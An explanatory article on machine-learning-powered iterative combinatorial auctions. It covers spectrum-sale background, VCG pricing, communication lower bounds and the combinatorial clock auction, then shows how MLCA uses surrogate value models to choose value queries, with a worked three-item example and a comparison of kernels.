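# Machine-learning-powered iterative combinatorial auctions: how learned value models choose the questions, and what is guaranteed

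## What problem does an iterative combinatorial auction solve, and why must it choose its questions?

A combinatorial auction sells several different items at once and lets bidders bid on bundles of items as well as single ones. Governments use the format to sell radio spectrum to mobile operators, and others have used it for bus routes, industrial procurement and television advertising slots. Bundles make the format attractive but also hard to run, because $m$ items form $2^m$ bundles, and no bidder can name a value for each of them once $m$ reaches a few dozen. An iterative combinatorial auction therefore questions bidders over several rounds and collects only a small number of answers. In the machine-learning-powered versions, the auctioneer trains a model on each bidder's answers and uses its predictions to decide what to ask next.

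### Bundles, values and efficiency

In a spectrum-sale example from *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (Seuken, Brero and Lubin, 2019), a mobile operator values a licence for British Columbia at 80 million dollars, a licence for Alberta at 60 million, and the two together at 200 million. The pair is worth 60 million more than the sum of its parts, so the licences are complements. Items are substitutes when the bundle is worth less than the sum of its parts, as with two blocks of frequencies in one region when the operator needs only one.

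Selling licences one by one is risky for bidders who want complements. To win both provinces, the operator may have to bid more than 80 million for British Columbia, and if a rival then takes Alberta, the operator has overpaid for half a network. This is called exposure risk, and Industry Canada's *Licensing Framework for Mobile Broadband Services (MBS)*, the rulebook for the country's 2014 spectrum sale, gives it as a main reason for allowing bids on packages. Bidders also faced a risk within the band on offer, because two incompatible families of equipment had developed in the United States, one for blocks B and C and one for blocks C1 and C2. Without package bids, a bidder could have won one block from each pair and completed neither.

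A bundle $x$ is a list of zeros and ones, with a one for each item it contains. Bidder $i$ has a private value function $v_i(x)$, which is zero for the empty bundle. A bidder who receives bundle $a_i$ and pays $p_i$ has utility $v_i(a_i) - p_i$. An allocation $a$ is feasible if no item goes to two bidders. Its social welfare $V(a)$ is the sum of the bidders' true values for what they receive, and its efficiency is $V(a)/V(a^*)$, where $a^*$ is the feasible allocation with the highest welfare. Welfare excludes payments because they only move money from bidders to the seller.

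Suppose a second operator also wants the two provinces, but regards them as substitutes (values in millions):

| | British Columbia | Alberta | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 80 | 60 | 200 |
| Bidder 2 | 100 | 130 | 150 |

The best allocation gives British Columbia to bidder 1 and Alberta to bidder 2, for a welfare of 210. Giving both licences to bidder 1 yields 200, an efficiency of about 95%.

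With two items anyone can check the possibilities by hand. In general the auctioneer has to solve the winner determination problem (WDP). Write $\hat v_i(x)$ for the value that bidder $i$ reported for bundle $x$, and let $z_i(x)$ equal 1 if bidder $i$ wins exactly that bundle and 0 otherwise:

$$\max_z \sum_i \sum_x \hat v_i(x)\, z_i(x)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \sum_{x:\,x_j=1} z_i(x) \le 1 \ \text{ for every item } j, \qquad \sum_x z_i(x) \le 1 \ \text{ for every bidder } i.$$

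The first constraint stops the auctioneer from selling an item twice, and the second lets each bidder win at most one of the reported bundles. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large instance, but commercial solvers handle hundreds of items and thousands of bids. Getting the values $\hat v_i$ is harder than solving the problem once they are known.

### The ideal auction, if bidders could report everything

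If every bidder could report a value for every bundle, economists would have an answer ready. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, the auctioneer solves the WDP on the reports and charges each bidder the loss that this bidder's presence causes the others:

$$p_i = \max_{a}\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(a_j) \;-\; \sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(a^*_j).$$

Here $a^*$ is the allocation with the highest reported total. The first term is the best the other bidders could do if bidder $i$ were absent, and the second is what they get under $a^*$. In the example, bidder 2 alone would take both licences, worth 150 to it, but under $a^*$ it gets only Alberta, worth 130, so bidder 1 pays 20. Bidder 1 alone would get 200 but gets 80 under $a^*$, so bidder 2 pays 120. The bidders' utilities are 60 and 10.

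Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy in this auction: it is a best choice whatever the others report. Substituting the payment into bidder $i$'s utility shows why:

$$u_i = \Big[v_i(a^*_i) + \sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(a^*_j)\Big] - \max_{a}\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(a_j).$$

The last term does not depend on bidder $i$'s report. The bracket is total welfare, calculated from bidder $i$'s true value and everyone else's reported values. The auctioneer maximises this sum when bidder $i$ reports truthfully, so lying cannot increase bidder $i$'s utility. If bidder 1 claimed that the pair was worth 230, it would win both licences, pay 150 and have a utility of 50 instead of 60.

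The argument requires the auctioneer to have a reported value for every bundle and to search over all of them. The 98 licences that Canada sold in 2014 form about $3 \times 10^{29}$ bundles. Industry Canada treated some blocks as interchangeable, so bidders only had to say how many of those they wanted, but this still left 54 possible choices in each of 14 areas, or roughly $10^{24}$ bundles before any caps on holdings. Bidders cannot report a value for every bundle at that scale.

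### Two kinds of question

An auctioneer who cannot learn a bidder's whole value function must ask about parts of it. In a value query, the auctioneer names a bundle and the bidder reports its value. In a demand query, the auctioneer names a price for each item and the bidder reports which bundle it would buy, which is the $x$ that maximises $v_i(x) - \sum_j p_j x_j$. At a price of 70 for each province, bidder 1 would answer "both" and bidder 2 would answer "Alberta", each for a profit of 60. Both bidders want Alberta, so its price is too low.

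Raising prices in this way is a search for clearing prices, at which every bidder can have a bundle they most want and the seller's revenue is as high as it can be at those prices. An allocation that clearing prices support is efficient. Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero (2026), in *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a convenient numerical test for bidders who each want a single bundle, and it extends to general values. Add up each bidder's best attainable utility at the prices, then add the prices themselves:

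$$L(p) = \sum_i \max_x\Big(v_i(x) - \sum_j p_j x_j\Big) + \sum_j p_j .$$

This total is never below the highest possible welfare, and it equals that welfare exactly when the prices clear the market.

Prices for single items cannot always do so, and they fail for the two provinces. Bidder 1 would pay another 120 to add Alberta to British Columbia, so Alberta must cost at least 120 to keep bidder 1 from buying both. Bidder 2 then gains at most 10 from Alberta, and would switch to British Columbia unless that licence cost at least 90. But bidder 1 values British Columbia alone at only 80 and will not buy it at 90. The minimum of $L$ is 215, at prices of 85 for British Columbia and 115 for Alberta. The best welfare is 210, so no single-item prices can close the gap of 5.

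Supporting prices of some kind always exist, but *Learning Competitive Equilibria in Noisy Combinatorial Markets* (2021) points out that in the worst case they are personalised bundle prices, with a separate price for each bidder and bundle. Setting each price equal to the bidder's value for the bundle always works, but the auctioneer would already need to know all those values.

### Why no auction can promise efficiency from a few answers

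Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that no sequence of questions can find the efficient allocation without uncovering all those prices. With general value functions, any procedure that always finds the efficient allocation must in the worst case transmit at least $2^m - 1$ numbers, as many as it takes to describe one bidder's complete value function.

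The proof needs only two bidders. The first has any value function $v$, and the second has the matching function $\tilde v(S) = v(M) - v(M \setminus S)$, where $M$ is the set of all items. Their values add up to $v(M)$ however the items are split, so every split is efficient. Now suppose a second pair, built the same way from a different function $v'$, led to the same messages and the same split. Each bidder answers from private values alone, so the same messages and split would also result if a first bidder with $v$ faced a second bidder matched to $v'$, or a first bidder with $v'$ faced one matched to $v$. To be efficient in both mixed cases, the split would have to give the first bidder a bundle that both maximizes and minimizes $v - v'$, which is possible only if the two functions are identical. Every value function therefore needs its own exchange of messages.

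Settling for approximate efficiency does not help much. With $n$ bidders, an auctioneer can secure at least $1/n$ of the best welfare by selling all the items as one bundle to the highest bidder. Nisan and Segal showed that, for a fixed number of bidders, guaranteeing any larger share takes a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of items. Their general lower bound, $\ln 2 \cdot \exp\left(m/(2n^2) - 2\ln n\right)$ bits for $m$ items, is weak when there are many bidders, and for Canada's 98 licences and 10 bidders it is less than one bit. But they also showed that guaranteeing more than half of the best welfare with two bidders takes at least $\binom{m}{m/2}$ bits, and this bound applies to larger auctions too because the remaining bidders might want nothing. For 40 items, they calculate that this is about 16 gigabytes, or 164 years of continuous typing. For 98 items it is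 about $2.5 \times 10^{28}$ bits.

These results hold even if every bidder answers honestly, so better incentives would not remove the obstacle, but restricting the value functions can. If all bidders' values satisfy the gross substitutes condition (roughly, raising the price of one item never makes a bidder drop another), clearing prices for single items exist and an auctioneer can find them with a modest number of messages. Spectrum values with complements between regions do not satisfy this condition. The theorem concerns the worst case. Nisan and Segal extended it to average performance under certain probability distributions but did not present those distributions as realistic, so an auction may still do very well on the values that operators actually have.

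Designers of practical auctions have therefore given up the guarantee. *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (Brero, Lubin and Seuken, 2021) caps the number of answers, for example at 500 per bidder, and aims for high efficiency in realistic simulated sales. Under a cap, efficiency depends heavily on which questions the auctioneer asks and how it generalises from the bundles a bidder has discussed to all the others. The paper distinguishes three ways to generalise. First, the auctioneer can assume a formula for bidders' values and ask only for its parameters, but spectrum values are too varied for one compact formula, and a government that picked one might favour the bidders it happened to fit. Second, the bidders can generalise themselves by answering demand queries, since naming the best bundle at given prices means comparing it with every other bundle. Third, a machine-learning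 model can extrapolate from the answers so far.

### The combinatorial clock auction

The combinatorial clock auction (CCA) relies on demand queries and is the usual benchmark for the learned formats. It is based on a design from *The Clock-Proxy Auction* (Ausubel, Cramton and Milgrom, 2005), which has a clock phase followed by a round of package bidding. *Market Design and the Evolution of the Combinatorial Clock Auction* (Ausubel and Baranov) traces its first uses to Trinidad and Tobago in 2005 and Britain in 2008. Between 2012 and 2014, ten countries used it to sell spectrum and raised about 20 billion US dollars. The largest of these sales was Canada's auction of the 700 MHz band in 2014.

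The 98 licences in Canada's auction covered seven blocks of frequencies in each of 14 service areas. Industry Canada grouped similar blocks into 56 products. In each round of the clock phase, it posted a price for each product, and each bidder named the one package it wanted at those prices. It then raised prices by 1% to 20%, with larger increases for products that had more excess demand in the previous round. Bidders saw the total demand for each product but not which bidders wanted it. The clock phase of a CCA stops once no product has more demand than supply.

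Activity rules kept bidders from staying silent until the end and then bidding. The rules tied the size of the package a bidder could request to its earlier requests, and a bidder who had cut back could return to a larger package only if that package had become relatively cheaper.

A bidder names only one package per clock round but may care about many, so in the second phase, the supplementary round, each bidder could submit sealed all-or-nothing bids on further packages. Bidders' choices in the clock rounds limited these bids. If a bidder had chosen package X in the final clock round when package Y cost 30 million more, its bid on Y could exceed its bid on X by at most 30 million. The ministry proposed a maximum of 500 packages per bidder. Rogers, a national operator, asked for 2,000. The ministry replied that its software imposed the limit and promised only that the limit would not fall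 below 500. According to Brero and colleagues, the final limit was 500, and several bidders reached it.

The winning combination was the one with the highest total value, with each bidder winning at most one package. Winners paid Vickrey prices, plus a surcharge where those prices fell short of what another bidder or group had offered for the same licences. The sale took 108 rounds over 22 business days, according to Industry Canada's *700 MHz Spectrum Auction FAQs*. Eight of the ten bidders won 97 of the 98 licences for 5.27 billion Canadian dollars.

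Both phases demand a lot of the bidders. They must repeatedly find their most profitable package, which laboratory subjects often fail to do, and then choose 500 packages from an enormous number with little guidance on which ones might matter. The payment rule does not guarantee truthful bidding either. In *Are Dynamic Vickrey Auctions Practical?*, Levin and Skrzypacz (2014) found equilibria in which bidders exaggerate their demand, understate it or bid to hurt rivals.

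### Four simulated spectrum sales

We don't know how efficient the Canadian sale was, because efficiency depends on the bidders' true values and operators do not publish theirs. One sale would also be a very small sample. Researchers therefore test auction designs on simulated bidders, whose value functions they know in full. Most work on learned auctions uses the Spectrum Auction Test Suite (*SATS*), a program that Weiss, Lubin and Seuken released in 2017. It generates random bidders from several value models, four of which recur in the tests.

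| Domain | Licences | Bidders | Modelled on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Synergy Value Model (GSVM) | 18 | 6 regional, 1 national | no particular sale; regions on two circles |
| Local Synergy Value Model (LSVM) | 18 | 5 regional, 1 national | no particular sale; regions on a grid |
| Single-Region Value Model (SRVM) | 29 | 7 of several types | British 4G sale, 2013 |
| Multi-Region Value Model (MRVM) | 98 | 3 local, 4 regional, 3 national | Canadian sale, 2014 |

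Papers report different item counts for the two larger domains, SRVM and MRVM. *Bayesian Optimization-based Combinatorial Assignment* (2022) counts every licence separately, as the table does. *Prices, Bids, Values* (2024) counts interchangeable licences as copies of one item, so SRVM has 3 items, with 6, 14 and 9 copies, and MRVM has 42 items with two or three copies each.

GSVM is the simplest of the four. A bundle gains a fixed percentage in value for every additional item the bidder cares about, so a sum of terms for single items and pairs of items describes each value function completely. In LSVM, the gain depends on how close the regions are to one another on the grid and follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, which is why *Deep Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (2019) rates LSVM as more complex than GSVM. In SRVM, each licence covers the whole country, and bidders differ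 in which frequency bands they want and how much they gain from combining blocks within or across bands.

MRVM is the largest and comes closest to a real sale. Bidder $i$'s value for bundle $x$ is a sum over regions $r$:

$$v_i(x) = \sum_r \beta_{i,r}\, P_r \cdot s_{i,r}\big(c_r(x)\big) \cdot \Gamma_i(r,x).$$

The population $P_r$ times the market share $\beta_{i,r}$ gives the number of subscribers. The bandwidth $c_r(x)$ adds up the bidder's blocks in the region, with a 20% bonus for holding two or more in the same band. The function $s$ converts bandwidth into money per subscriber along an S-shaped curve, so a first block may be worth little alone, and blocks beyond a good level of service add little. The factor $\Gamma$ depends on the type of bidder. A local bidder values only a few chosen regions, and a regional bidder discounts regions by their distance from its headquarters. A national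 bidder loses a share of the total for each region it fails to cover, which is the British Columbia and Alberta effect on a national scale.

Weiss and colleagues also wrote the MRVM winner determination problem as a compact integer program over the model's parameters, which avoids listing bundles. A solver found the optimum for a sale of Canada's size in a median of 12 seconds, so researchers can report efficiency exactly. They tuned the model to the Canadian bids, treating those bids as true values, and compared 1,000 simulated sales with the real one. National operators won an average of 26.0 licences in the simulations and 27.7 in the real sale, while regional operators won 4.7 and 3.25. The model leaves out the spectrum that operators already own and any gains from combining different bands, and Weiss and colleagues had no second sale of similar complexity with published bids to check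 it against.

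## How does a learned model choose the next question?

The machine learning-powered combinatorial auction (MLCA) of Brero and colleagues uses value queries, and the auctioneer never announces a price. In each round, the auctioneer finds the allocation that would be best if its models of the bidders were right, then asks each bidder to report its value for the bundle it would receive. The auctioneer adds the answers to the training data for the next round. It uses the models only to choose questions, and bases the final allocation on the values that bidders reported.

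### The first batch of questions

The auctioneer starts by sending each bidder value queries about a different set of bundles, drawn uniformly at random. Bidders can also volunteer values for a limited number of bundles at this stage, known as push bids. Without this initial data, the first models would make useless predictions and the auctioneer would waste rounds on them. Drawing bundles at random also spreads the data over the bundle space. Brero and colleagues chose the number of initial queries using simulated auctions, settling on 50 of 100 queries for GSVM, 60 of 500 for LSVM and 50 of 500 for MRVM.

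*Prices, Bids, Values* objects that random bundles are hard for bidders to value because they match none of their plans. They are also of little use as bids, because they almost always overlap. In MRVM, a random bundle contains each of the 98 licences with probability one half, so two random bundles have no licence in common with probability $(3/4)^{98}$, or about 1 in 1.8 trillion. Even with 50 random bundles from each of ten bidders, the chance that any two bidders could both win is below one in ten million. If the auction stopped there, one bidder would win about half the licences and the rest would go unsold, so the later questions have to produce the bids that can be combined.

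### From answers to the next question

For each bidder $i$, the auctioneer trains a surrogate model $\tilde v_i$ on only that bidder's report set $R_i$. The model predicts a value for every bundle, including those the bidder has not reported on. Different bidders can have different types of model. Training the models jointly, so that each also learns from other bidders' answers, might improve their predictions, but *Prices, Bids, Values* warns that it would also give each bidder a more direct influence on its rivals' models.

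The simplest surrogate that Brero and colleagues consider is a linear regression with one weight per item:

$$\tilde v_i(x) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j .$$

There is no constant term, so the empty bundle gets a value of zero. The auctioneer chooses the weights that minimise

$$c \sum_k \Big(\hat v_{ik} - \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_{ikj}\Big)^2 + \sum_j w_{ij}^2 ,$$

where $\hat v_{ik}$ is the value that the bidder reported for its $k$-th bundle $x_{ik}$. The first part penalises errors on the reports. The second part favours small weights and is there because the reports alone do not settle the answer: 50 reports cannot pin down 98 weights. When $c$ is very large, the result is the minimum-norm regression, which fits the reports as closely as possible and, among equally good fits, takes the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. In practice it divides unexplained value equally. If a bidder has reported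 only that B and C together are worth 3, each gets a weight of 1.5. Such a model cannot represent complements or substitutes, and more flexible surrogates can, but linear weights are enough to show where the questions come from.

Next the auctioneer looks for the feasible allocation with the highest predicted welfare:

$$\tilde a \in \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal F} \sum_i \tilde v_i(a_i),$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the set of all feasible allocations. This is the ML-based WDP, and $\tilde a$ is the learned optimum. The ordinary winner determination problem chooses among the few hundred bundles that each bidder has valued, whereas this one ranges over all $2^m$. With linear surrogates it is still easy, because each item simply goes to the bidder with the largest positive weight for it. Written as an integer program, a sale with 98 items and 10 bidders has 980 yes-or-no variables, and a commercial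 solver needs a few milliseconds. The question for bidder $i$ is then the value of $\tilde a_i$, the bundle it would receive.

Often a bidder has already valued that bundle, and asking again would waste a question. The auctioneer then solves the ML-based WDP once more for that bidder, considering only allocations that give it a bundle outside its report set, and asks about the bundle it gets in the new solution. Brero and colleagues call this the next-best query. In the integer program it takes one extra constraint for each bundle $x$ that the bidder has reported:

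$$\sum_{j:\,x_j=1} (1-a_{ij}) + \sum_{j:\,x_j=0} a_{ij} \ge 1 ,$$

where $a_{ij}$ is 1 if bidder $i$ gets item $j$. The left side counts the items on which the new bundle differs from $x$, so the two cannot be identical. The empty bundle counts as reported at a value of zero, which rules it out as well.

A next-best query replaces the question for one bidder only, so the bundles in a round's questions may overlap. This does no harm, because that bidder has already reported a value for the replaced bundle. After the round, the auctioneer has a reported value for every bundle in the learned optimum and could sell the items that way.

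Brero and colleagues also interpret the predicted values as personalised prices, which an efficient allocation may require in the worst case. At these prices, the learned optimum maximises the seller's revenue. The prices exist only inside the surrogates, so the auctioneer doesn't have to send each bidder $2^{98}$ of them. *Prices, Bids, Values* reports that most later designs in this line choose their value queries in the same way.

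### Why the questions must fit together

A bid helps only if other bidders have made bids that leave its items free. For example, a high value for the pair British Columbia and Alberta doesn't help if every rival bid includes Alberta.

Suppose the auctioneer asked each bidder about the bundle with the highest predicted value under that bidder's surrogate. Extra licences rarely reduce a bundle's value, so this would usually be everything on sale, or close to it. Ten bidders would face the same question, and only one of them could win the bundle. Demand queries have a milder version of this problem. Each bidder picks its favourite bundle without knowing what the others want, so the picks usually overlap or leave items unallocated.

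The bundles in a learned optimum divide the items between the bidders, so if the bidders' answers confirm the predictions, the auctioneer immediately has a good allocation. Otherwise, the answers reveal errors in the predictions for the bundles that looked best, and the next round of training corrects them. *iMLCA* (2020), which develops a version of the auction where bidders answer with ranges instead of exact values, describes the loop this way.

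When a surrogate overrates a bundle, that bundle tends to appear in the learned optimum, and the bidder's answer lowers the prediction. But the auction may never ask about a bundle that the surrogate underrates, so that error can remain.

Compatibility also matters more as the auction goes on. Early on, bids that clash do little harm, because the auctioneer mostly needs data. Nobody will use the models after the last round, so, as *Prices, Bids, Values* argues, the final answers are useful only as bids that the auctioneer can combine.

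### Marginal economies and the question budget

If the auctioneer asked only about the main economy, it would learn a lot about who should win but little about how to compute payments. Under the VCG rule, bidder $i$'s payment depends on the highest total value the others could achieve without it. That total depends heavily on the others' values for the items bidder $i$ is winning, but the auctioneer would never ask the others about those items because the learned optimum keeps assigning them to bidder $i$.

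MLCA therefore repeats the procedure for every marginal economy. To generate questions for the economy without bidder 3, the auctioneer sets aside bidder 3 and its reports, finds the allocation with the highest predicted welfare among the rest, and asks each of them about the bundle it would receive. With $n$ bidders, each bidder gets $n$ questions per round, one from the main economy and $n-1$ from marginal economies. The auctioneer tracks the questions it has already generated in the round so that no bidder gets the same one twice. It also shuffles each bidder's questions so the bidder cannot easily tell which economy a question came from.

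The length of the auction follows from the budget. With a cap of $Q^{\max}$ questions per bidder, of which $Q^{\text{init}}$ go on random bundles, the number of rounds is

$$T = \left\lfloor \frac{Q^{\max}-Q^{\text{init}}}{n} \right\rfloor .$$

For ten bidders, a cap of 500 and 50 initial questions, this formula gives 45 rounds. The number of rounds varies widely with the number of bidders. Brero and colleagues calculate that with the same cap and 100 initial questions, two bidders would have 200 rounds and a hundred bidders only four. They therefore let the auctioneer set the number of questions per round, $Q^{\text{round}}$, which replaces $n$ in the formula. With few bidders, the auctioneer generates several sets of questions before sending them out together. With many, each bidder gets its main-economy question plus questions from $Q^{\text{round}}-1$ marginal economies picked at random.

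According to *Prices, Bids, Values*, three of every four questions are usually marginal questions. At four questions a round, the 450 remaining after MRVM's initial batch are enough for 112 rounds. Brero and colleagues report 114 rounds for their simulated MRVM auctions and about 140 for the clock auction.

Random sampling slightly weakens the case for compatible questions. The auctioneer may ask bidder 1 about its share of the best allocation without bidder 3, but not ask bidder 2 about its share in the same round, because bidder 2's sample did not include that economy. Only the main-economy questions always form a complete allocation. Sampling still takes a lot of computation. With ten bidders and four questions each per round, the auctioneer runs the procedure 31 times per round, or about 3,500 times in a sale of 112 rounds. Each run may need a further optimisation for every bidder whose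 first question was a repeat.

### The final allocation

After the last round the auctioneer puts the surrogates aside and solves the winner determination problem on the reports:

$$a^{\text{MLCA}} \in \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal F_R} \sum_i \hat v_i(a_i),$$

where $\mathcal F_R$ contains only those feasible allocations in which every bidder receives a bundle from its report set, possibly the empty one. The auctioneer could make further assumptions, for instance that a bidder who values a bundle at 9 would also pay 9 for a larger one, but in the basic version a bidder wins exactly what it has valued or wins nothing.

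The surrogates predict a value for every bundle, and in a 2017 paper Brero, Lubin and Seuken used these predictions to fill in missing values when allocating the items. They dropped this approach in *Combinatorial Auctions via Machine Learning-based Preference Elicitation* (2018), the forerunner of MLCA, noting that the change has important consequences for incentives. It also means that a prediction error can waste one of the auctioneer's questions but cannot by itself give a bidder a bundle for which they never reported a value.

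### A three-item example

Suppose that an auctioneer is selling items A, B and C to two bidders with the following values:

| | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Bidder 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 10 |

Bidder 2's values are additive, so any bundle is worth the sum of its items. For bidder 1, A and B are complements. The efficient allocation gives AB to bidder 1 and C to bidder 2, for a welfare of 13. The second-best allocation gives A to bidder 1 and BC to bidder 2, for a welfare of 11.

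The auctioneer knows none of this. It starts with two random questions each, and both bidders answer truthfully. Bidder 1 reports 4 for A and 3 for BC, and bidder 2 reports 3 for B and 7 for AC. The most that the auctioneer could achieve with these four reports is a welfare of 7. The surrogates are minimum-norm linear regressions, and the auction then runs for two rounds:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
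|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1's weights for A, B, C | 4, 1.5, 1.5 | 4, 5, −2 |
| Bidder 2's weights for A, B, C | 3.5, 3, 3.5 | 3, 3, 4 |
| Learned optimum | A to 1, BC to 2 | AB to 1, C to 2 |
| Questions to bidder 1 | AB | B, ABC |
| Questions to bidder 2 | BC | C, ABC |
| Best welfare from reports afterwards | 11 | 13 |

In round 1, bidder 1 has the larger weight for A, and bidder 2 has the larger weights for B and C. The allocation with the highest predicted welfare therefore gives A to bidder 1 and BC to bidder 2, for a total of 4 + 6.5 = 10.5. Bidder 2 has not yet valued BC, so the auctioneer asks about it, and bidder 2 reports 7. Bidder 1 has already valued A, so the auctioneer needs a next-best query for bidder 1.

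The restricted problem excludes A, BC and the empty bundle for bidder 1. If bidder 2 gets the remaining items, the predicted totals for bidder 1's other options are AB 9, B 8.5, AC 8.5, C 8 and ABC 7. AB has the highest total, so the auctioneer asks bidder 1 about AB. If the empty bundle were allowed, giving everything to bidder 2 would win with a predicted total of 10, and the auctioneer would have nothing to ask bidder 1.

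The surrogate predicts 5.5 for AB, and bidder 1 answers 9. To fit 4 for A and 9 for AB, the regression has to give B a weight of 5, and to fit 3 for BC it then has to give C a weight of −2. Bidder 1's true values are 2 for B and 1 for C, so both weights are badly wrong. This happens because a linear model can only assign the extra value of the pair to one of the two items. Bidder 2's three reports, by contrast, give exactly its true values.

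With the round 2 weights, the predicted best allocation gives A and B to bidder 1 and C to bidder 2. This is the efficient allocation, and its predicted welfare of 13 is correct. Bidder 2 has not yet valued C on its own, so the auctioneer asks for that value, and bidder 2 answers 4. Bidder 1 has already valued AB, so it gets another next-best query. Of the four bundles it has not yet valued, B gives the highest predicted total, 12, which is 5 for bidder 1 with B plus 7 for bidder 2 with AC. Bidder 1 answers 2 for B.

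The other two questions come from the marginal economies, each of which contains one bidder because there are only two in the auction. Bidder 2's surrogate gives the highest value to ABC, which bidder 2 has not yet valued, and bidder 2 answers 10. Bidder 1's surrogate gives the highest value to AB, because the weight for C is negative, but bidder 1 has already valued AB. The best bundle it has not valued is ABC, for which the surrogate predicts 7 and bidder 1 answers 10. The payments will depend on these two answers. The description of round 1 omits the marginal questions for brevity. They would also have been about ABC for both bidders, and round 2 would still have found the efficient allocation.

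Solving the final winner determination problem gives an allocation with a reported value of 9 + 4 = 13, so the auction is efficient. The auction saves the bidders little effort in an example this small, since each has valued five of its seven possible bundles.

The next-best query in round 1 led to a better allocation. The 2018 forerunner had no such query. It asked nothing of a bidder who had already valued its bundle in the learned optimum, and it stopped once all bidders had valued their bundles in that optimum. It ran this procedure once for the main economy and once for each marginal economy. With the reports above, the main run would have asked bidder 2 about BC and bidder 1 about nothing. After bidder 2's answer of 7, the learned optimum would again have given A to bidder 1 and BC to bidder 2. Both bidders had already valued those bundles, so the run would have ended. The marginal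 runs would have added only the two answers for ABC, leaving a welfare of 11, an efficiency of 85%. Bidder 1's surrogate underrated AB, and the procedure would never have asked the question that could correct it.

A third round shows why the auctioneer should not let the surrogates decide the final allocation. Bidder 1 has now reported 4 for A, 2 for B and 9 for AB, which no set of three weights can match. The closest fit to all five of its reports gives A 5.5, B 2.75 and C 1. Bidder 2's weight for B is 3, so the learned optimum again gives A to bidder 1 and BC to bidder 2, with a predicted welfare of 12.5 and a true welfare of 11. The extra data has made the linear surrogate's proposal worse than in the previous round. The sale is still efficient because the auctioneer still has the reports of 9 for AB and 4 for C, and no other combination of reports beats them.

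## Which models can learn a bidder's values from so few answers?

In a sale the size of Canada's, the auctioneer collects at most 500 values from each bidder, and only about 50 before it first uses a surrogate to choose a question. From these it must predict the bidder's value for all $2^{98}$ bundles. Countless value functions fit these reports but differ on the other bundles, so every type of surrogate relies on some assumption about what bidders' values look like, and choosing a type largely means choosing an assumption. The auctioneer must also find the allocation with the highest predicted welfare hundreds of times per auction, which rules out some models that predict well.

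### Linear regression and kernels

Linear regression assumes that an item adds the same amount to every bundle. In the three-item example, it could not represent bidder 1's bonus of 3 for the pair AB, so after three reports its weight for C, which is outside the pair, was −2 instead of the true value of 1.

Brero and colleagues get around this with support vector regression. It turns each bundle into a longer list of features $\varphi(x)$, for example one for every pair of items, and fits a linear model to those. Errors smaller than a threshold $\varepsilon$ carry no penalty. The auctioneer never has to write the features out, because the prediction depends only on comparisons with the bundles $x_{ik}$ that the bidder has already valued:

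$$\tilde v_i(x) = \sum_k \gamma_{ik}\,\kappa(x, x_{ik}), \qquad \kappa(x,x') = \varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(x').$$

Training sets the numbers $\gamma_{ik}$, which are zero for reports that the model fits to within $\varepsilon$. The function $\kappa$, called the kernel, measures how similar two bundles are, and it determines what the surrogate can represent. Brero and colleagues tried three besides the linear one:

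- quadratic: $\kappa(x,x') = x\cdot x' + \lambda (x\cdot x')^2$
- exponential: $\kappa(x,x') = \exp(x\cdot x'/\lambda)$
- Gaussian: $\kappa(x,x') = \exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/\lambda)$

Here $x\cdot x'$ is the number of items the two bundles share, $\lVert x-x'\rVert^2$ is the number in only one of them, and $\lambda$ is a setting the auctioneer tunes.

Multiplying out the square shows that the quadratic kernel amounts to one weight per item and one per pair:

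$$\tilde v_i(x) = \sum_j w_j x_j + \sum_{j<j'} w_{jj'}\,x_j x_{j'}.$$

This form can represent bidder 1's values exactly, with a weight of 3 on the pair AB. The regression can't recover that solution from only three reports, but it gets close. With $\lambda=1$ and an exact fit, it puts weights of 2.6 on B, 0.2 on C and 2.4 on the pair AB. It predicts a value of 9.4 for all three items together, which are worth 10, while the linear model predicted 7.

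The quadratic kernel can also represent every bidder in GSVM, the simplest of the four simulated domains. A bundle's value in GSVM is the sum of the values $v_j$ of the items in it that the bidder cares about, multiplied by $1 + 0.2(k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of such items. Setting $w_j = v_j$ and $w_{jj'} = 0.2(v_j + v_{j'})$ for these items reproduces the rule exactly, because each item then adds 20% of its own value for every other such item in the bundle. For items worth 10, 20 and 30, the rule gives $60 \times 1.4 = 84$, and the weights give $60 + 6 + 8 + 10 = 84$.

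A bidder who needs three licences together and has no use for one or two of them is beyond this surrogate. All the weights would have to be zero to match the singles and pairs, so it would also predict zero for the three. The exponential and Gaussian kernels have no such limit and can match any value function. Brero and colleagues measured how well each kernel predicts in 2021, by training it on randomly drawn bundles and averaging the absolute error over all $2^{18}$ bundles:

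| Kernel | GSVM, 50 reports | GSVM, 200 reports | LSVM, 50 reports | LSVM, 200 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 13.20 | 12.72 | 23.12 | 18.85 |
| Quadratic | 8.54 | 0.02 | 19.50 | 15.13 |
| Exponential | 15.27 | 6.63 | 16.37 | 11.54 |
| Gaussian | 25.05 | 16.96 | 19.70 | 12.79 |

The sample sizes come from the paper's table headings. The text gives larger sizes, but the headings are more consistent with other researchers' results for the quadratic kernel in LSVM.

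In GSVM, the linear model hardly improves with four times the data, because its error comes from its linear form. The quadratic model's error almost vanishes, because the model has only 171 weights, one for each of the 18 items and 153 pairs, and 200 reports can determine them. For the 98 licences of MRVM, the quadratic model has 4,851 weights, far more than the number of questions any bidder will answer. A model that can represent any set of values can still be inaccurate. The Gaussian kernel was worse than the linear one in GSVM, even at the most accurate setting that Brero and colleagues reported.

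In LSVM, the exponential kernel predicted values best but led to worse allocations than the quadratic kernel. With 200 reports, the allocation with the highest predicted welfare was 84.7% efficient under the exponential kernel and 92.6% under the quadratic kernel, because the solver ran out of time on the more complicated exponential model. In MRVM, the quadratic kernel's error at the largest sample size was about a fifth lower than the linear kernel's, though Brero and colleagues marked these results as preliminary. They chose the quadratic kernel for their auction.

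### Small neural networks

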